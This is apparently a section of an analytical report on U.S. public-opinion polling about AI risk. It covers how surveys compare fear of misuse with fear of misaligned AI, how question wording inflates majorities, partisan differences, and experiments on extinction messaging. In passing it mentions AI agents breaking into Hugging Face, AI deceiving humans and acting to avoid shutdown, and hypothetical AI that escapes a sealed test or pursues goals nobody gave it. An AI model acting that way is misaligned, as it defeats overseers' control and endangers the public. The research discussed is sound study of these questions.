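People who answered in their own words mentioned misuse more often than autonomous machines. Civiqs used AI to sort each answer into one category, based on the concern expressed most strongly, and staff reviewed the results. Many answers in the autonomous AI category mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet, the computer system in those films. The 12% in the category "lack of control and regulation" mostly wanted somebody to control the companies, so they should not be added to the autonomous AI group. The largest category,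 at 21%, combines a chatbot's own errors with the spread of misinformation, so the exact share for misuse is uncertain.

The ranking by Travis M. shows a similar pattern, with AI misinformation in first place, but its wording favours misuse. Participants read about scams in which a caller fakes the voice of someone they know, which already happens, while superintelligence was described as a "hypothetical scenario" in which an AI "gains the power to shape civilization, potentially in ways harmful to humanity". Some of the gap between scams, in 2nd place, and superintelligence, in 13th, may therefore reflect a preference for present dangers over future ones. Ceding control came higher, in 7th place, and its longer description used familiar examples such as the algorithms that choose people's videos. The longer description of superintelligence also mixes misuse with misalignment. It starts with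 one person using such a system to rule the world, then raises the question of whether anyone could control it at all.

The correlations between the answers matter more here than the ranking. People who worried more about one of the 16 concerns tended to worry more about the others. The average correlation was 0.48 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation. Someone who worries a lot about scams probably worries about superintelligence too. If this holds beyond these 403 people, the public isn't split between those who fear criminals and those who fear machines, which would help explain why campaigners can combine the two fears so easily.

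In Bryson Gillette's survey, human misuse and AI misalignment scored almost the same. Respondents read a description of "expert-level AI" that can independently pursue complex goals, then judged whether each of six risks was a good reason not to develop it. For each risk, between 59% and 64% said it was. Respondents could say this of every risk, so their answers don't show which one mattered most to them.

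Bryson Gillette also reports that people who know more about AI are more worried. Of those who scored high on knowledge, 72% considered the risk of AI pursuing goals in harmful ways a good reason not to build expert-level AI, compared with 56% of those who scored low. But people earned points for answering that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who believes that has a reason to worry, so the link between knowledge and worry is partly built into the score.

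Support for human control is high in the AP-NORC poll, but about as many people wanted the government to protect workers, and none of the reported priorities was about stopping criminals or terrorists. The poll therefore can't show that people care more about control than about misuse. Civiqs and Travis M. did compare the two, and misuse came out ahead. But they collected their answers in 2025, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so the margin may have changed.

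### How far to trust a campaigner's poll

The Future of Life Institute published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) in October 2025. When it launched the Statement on Superintelligence that month, it cited a new poll as proof that the technology lacked public support. The published survey found more support for regulation than for prohibition. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, while 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed.

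The AI Policy Institute deserves some credit for its methods. It published the wording of every question, and on most policy questions it had respondents choose between two positions, each paired with its strongest objection. This is a harder test of support for a policy than asking whether people want AI to be safe.

One of the AI Policy Institute's main findings looks doubtful. The institute reports that concern about AI rises steeply with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over, and calls this the widest demographic split in its study. Gottfried and colleagues found nearly the reverse in a Pew survey, where 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. The surveys asked different questions, but they also chose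 their samples differently. The institute used online panels that anyone can join, while Pew and AP-NORC recruit their panels by random sampling, so the Pew and AP-NORC results deserve more weight.

### How a vague question builds a majority

Suppose that 35 of 100 voters fear only people who misuse AI, 20 fear only AI that escapes control, 20 fear both and 25 fear neither. (These numbers are invented.) Each voter supports measures against the dangers he or she fears and no others. A pollster asks them three questions:

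1. Should the government protect the public from an AI catastrophe? Everyone who fears anything agrees, which makes 75.
2. Should companies check the identity of customers who want help with dangerous biology? The people who fear misuse agree, which makes 55.
3. Should the government limit how fast AI systems may improve themselves? The people who fear loss of control agree, which makes 40.

A senator with a bill to limit AI self-improvement could truthfully say that 75% of voters want protection from an AI catastrophe, although only 40% have a reason to support the bill.

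A question that names both misuse and misalignment can't show which one respondents fear, and neither can a question that names neither. The AI Policy Institute's most successful policy question named both. One option required safety measures from companies, with guardrails to stop AI from being "used to create bioweapons or to evade human control". The other had no such regulation and held users responsible for anything illegal. Voters chose the first by 78% to 8%. A voter who feared only terrorists and a voter who feared only runaway agents could both choose it. The second option was also weak because punishing users doesn't address the fear of an agent that no user instructed.

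Answers to the institute's other questions suggest that the 78% didn't depend on bioweapons. In a separate question, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it. But respondents were asked to agree or disagree with a statement, and people tend to agree with one that sounds reasonable when agreeing has no consequences and nobody offers an alternative.

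Answers from the same 1,007 voters show how much support for a restriction depends on the alternative offered. In the survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. The institute also asked the voters to choose between an alternative and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves such systems safe. The two proposals have the same purpose, though they differ in scope because a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than people. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards.

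A headline about public support for a ban could use either figure. The 42-point gap between them comes entirely from which alternative to a ban respondents were offered, and it is larger than any gap these polls found between Democrats and Republicans.

### Democrats and Republicans

The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", and on questions about controlling AI they are small. Support for an off switch was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans. The parties were one point apart on waiting to build smarter-than-human AI.

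The differences were larger on measures against foreign states and other attackers, which Republicans supported more than Democrats did. Republican support was 11 points higher for export controls, nine points higher for national-security testing of the most capable models and six points higher for cybersecurity requirements for developers. Democratic support was six points higher for government-led safety standards and for coordination with other countries. The sample included only about 340 Republicans and, judging by the institute's margin of error, chance could explain most gaps of less than about ten points. Only the gap on export controls is clearly larger.

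The institute also overstates Republican support for regulation. It claims in a report heading that every oversight measure it tested has the support of more than 65% of Republicans, but the figures in the same report are 61% for government-led standards and 49% for international coordination.

Other surveys mostly show little difference between the parties in fear of AI. Civiqs found that 66% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans did not trust AI to be safe. In the Clearer Thinking study, conservatives were slightly less concerned than progressives about inequality and discrimination, but politics had no clear relation to the other 14 concerns, including scams, authoritarian control and superintelligence. This fits the news coverage, in which right-leaning outlets wrote about both misuse and human extinction.

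Democrats and Republicans may be moving apart on whether AI is advancing too quickly. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), a poll from late May and early June, found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought it was. In AP-NORC's late September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Between the two polls, Democrats led the response to Jacob Coxon's resignation and President Trump dismissed calls to slow down, so voters may have followed their politicians. But polls with different samples and questions can easily differ by several points, so confirming a shift would require a third survey with the same wording as one of the first two.

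AP-NORC's figures also show how people can share a goal but disagree about what to give up for it. Similar shares of Republicans and Democrats wanted AI kept under human control. Republicans were more likely to consider economic growth and competition with countries like China highly important, while Democrats were more likely to say so of the environment. A Republican who wants both human control and a lead over China has a reason to support an off switch, which would do little to reduce that lead, and a reason to oppose limits on how fast AI is developed.

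### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of the extinction statement often say that fear of a distant catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested this *distraction hypothesis* in three experiments with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and the United Kingdom.

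They divided participants at random into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Two others read the same number about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and benefits. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these were and how much they would matter.

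The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both experiments that used this scale. They did not reduce ratings of its capability to cause present harms, which rose slightly in the first experiment and showed no reliable change in the third. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

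One result did fit the hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the large number of comparisons. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

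People who worry about existential risk welcomed the finding. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats it as proof that the common claim of distraction "simply is not true". The correlations in the Clearer Thinking study support the post's title, since people who worried about one danger tended to worry about the others. But the experiments measured ratings, and a person can rate any number of problems highly. They do not show whether the dangers compete for limited room on a newspaper's front page, in a ministry's budget or on a legislature's calendar.

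*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Experiments with headlines cannot settle whether they are right. The state AI committees' reports are some evidence against their argument, because they covered disinformation but not AI pursuing its own goals. However, those committees may not be typical of the governments that held summits on catastrophic risk.

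The version of the argument that Swoboda and colleagues examine is also about institutions. In one form, the claim is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. They doubt the first step, because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. They also doubt that more investment must mean less attention to present harms, since companies want to protect their brands. But they accept that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

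Hoes and Gilardi's experiments concern the debate over present harms and long-term risk, and they reveal little about the distinction between misuse and misalignment. The "existential" story was mainly about AI that escapes human control, while the "immediate" story combined biased decisions, which can be unintentional, with deepfake pornography, which people make deliberately.

### Leading with extinction or with everyday harms

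Talk of extinction may do little to build support for preventing it, even if it does no harm to other causes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that three years of prominent warnings have failed to produce a public movement, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Trippenbach and Scala, who work for the Seismic Foundation, take extinction seriously, and their advice is about tactics for increasing public pressure for rules on AI, including rules against catastrophe.

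An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, *maximum difference scaling*, prevents people from giving every message the highest rating.

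Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they respond more to dangers they can connect with their own lives. For example, a parent can much more easily imagine losing a child to a chatbot's bad advice than imagine a takeover by superintelligent machines. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations on AI, and the message test doesn't distinguish between them.

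The test has limits too. Some theme has to come last, even if all six would move people, so the ranking doesn't show that warnings of extinction have no effect. Each theme had only three messages, so one about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality was enough to lower the average for mental health. The winning theme also has a weakness. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected that worry with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

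The events of September 2026 are some evidence against this advice. Coxon warned about superintelligence and death, and within days governors, senators and representatives were calling for regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues could reply that alarm among politicians isn't a public movement, and they note that when few voters care strongly about an issue, elites and lobbyists decide it. But that is also a reason to keep warning about extinction, because a message that doesn't move most voters may still persuade the few hundred people who write the laws.

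A movement built on everyday harms would also have to address catastrophic ones. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and suicide will lead to compulsory testing, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, which would also help against larger dangers. They compare this to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a single environmental agenda, but they admit that it might not happen. They worry that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to bar AI companions for minors is close to that kind of law.

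Tests for one harm wouldn't automatically cover another either. Testing whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself doesn't measure whether it would help make a pathogen or leave a sealed test environment. An agency set up to run the first kind of test could add the others, much as Dario Amodei told the Senate in 2023, but somebody would have to ask for them, and supporters who joined because of their children might not. Campaigners who use anger about one harm to win rules against another also risk being accused of hiding their real purpose.

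### The comparison these experiments leave out

None of these experiments randomly varied whether a person or an AI system was to blame for the same harm. Trippenbach and colleagues come fairly close, since they found that the theme of weapons of mass destruction, which usually need someone who wants to use them, did better than existential risk. But a weapon is also easier to picture than extinction, so the result may have nothing to do with blame.

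*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also comes close to comparing responses to misuse and misalignment. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) The researchers randomly gave AI experts one of four texts: an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarises fears about alignment; a WIRED article about a way to block malicious use of AI; a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies; or a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The WIRED article served as the neutral baseline because it doesn't mention AGI or extinction. But it also describes a solution, while Russell describes a problem. If the WIRED and Russell readers answered differently, the cause could be the danger, the author, the tone or the hopeful ending.

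Travis M. also ran an experiment, but varied the amount of detail. About half of the 403 participants saw one sentence on each concern, and the rest also saw a longer description with examples. The longer text raised concern by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring about polls, because it suggests that a little more explanation doesn't change answers much. The experiment didn't test what happens when participants read an explanation with a different culprit.

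A better experiment would keep the harm constant. All participants would read that a virus designed by an AI system had killed a million people. Half would read that a terrorist group had ordered the design, and half that the AI had produced it while pursuing a goal nobody had given it. Researchers would ask both groups about customer checks, limits on self-improvement and an off switch. If the answers were much the same, Richard Ngo's proposal to drop the distinction would look better as a way of talking to the public. If one group wanted customer checks and the other wanted limits on self-improvement, campaigners who don't say who or what caused the harm would be collecting support for measures that many of their supporters wouldn't choose.

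### Concern, support and action

Fewer people support a law on AI than are concerned about AI, and fewer still would vote on the issue. Advocates often blur these differences by quoting a figure for concern as evidence of support, or a figure for support as evidence of how people would vote. In AP-NORC's September poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, which is a concern. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 65% preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, which is support for a measure. Neither question measured whether people would act on their views.

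Support can also be broad but shallow. An off switch is popular partly because respondents weren't told what it meant. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges this and lists several possible meanings with very different drawbacks, from licences for computing hardware to cutting the power to a data centre. Voters who like the idea of a switch might object if a regulator used it to shut down software their employer depends on.

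There is less evidence about action, and it is less encouraging for campaigners. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Even the message test measured what people thought would make them act, and people often overestimate how much they will do. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in some of their experiments to support and sign a petition, which is closer to action, but they based their conclusions about distraction on the ratings.

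Far more people express concern about AI in surveys than sign petitions about it. If 64% of American adults think AI is moving too fast, that is more than 150 million people. The Statement on Superintelligence had 134,015 signatures on its organisers' list, which would be fewer than one for every thousand of those people even if every signer were an American adult. Most people had probably never heard of the statement, so the low number is better evidence of limited reach than of indifference. But a legislator who wonders whether a vote on AI will lose her the next election has reason to look at petition numbers as well as polls.

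In the institute's June poll, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. People can expect this without planning to change their own vote. Those who do want to vote based on AI may have trouble choosing a party. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.
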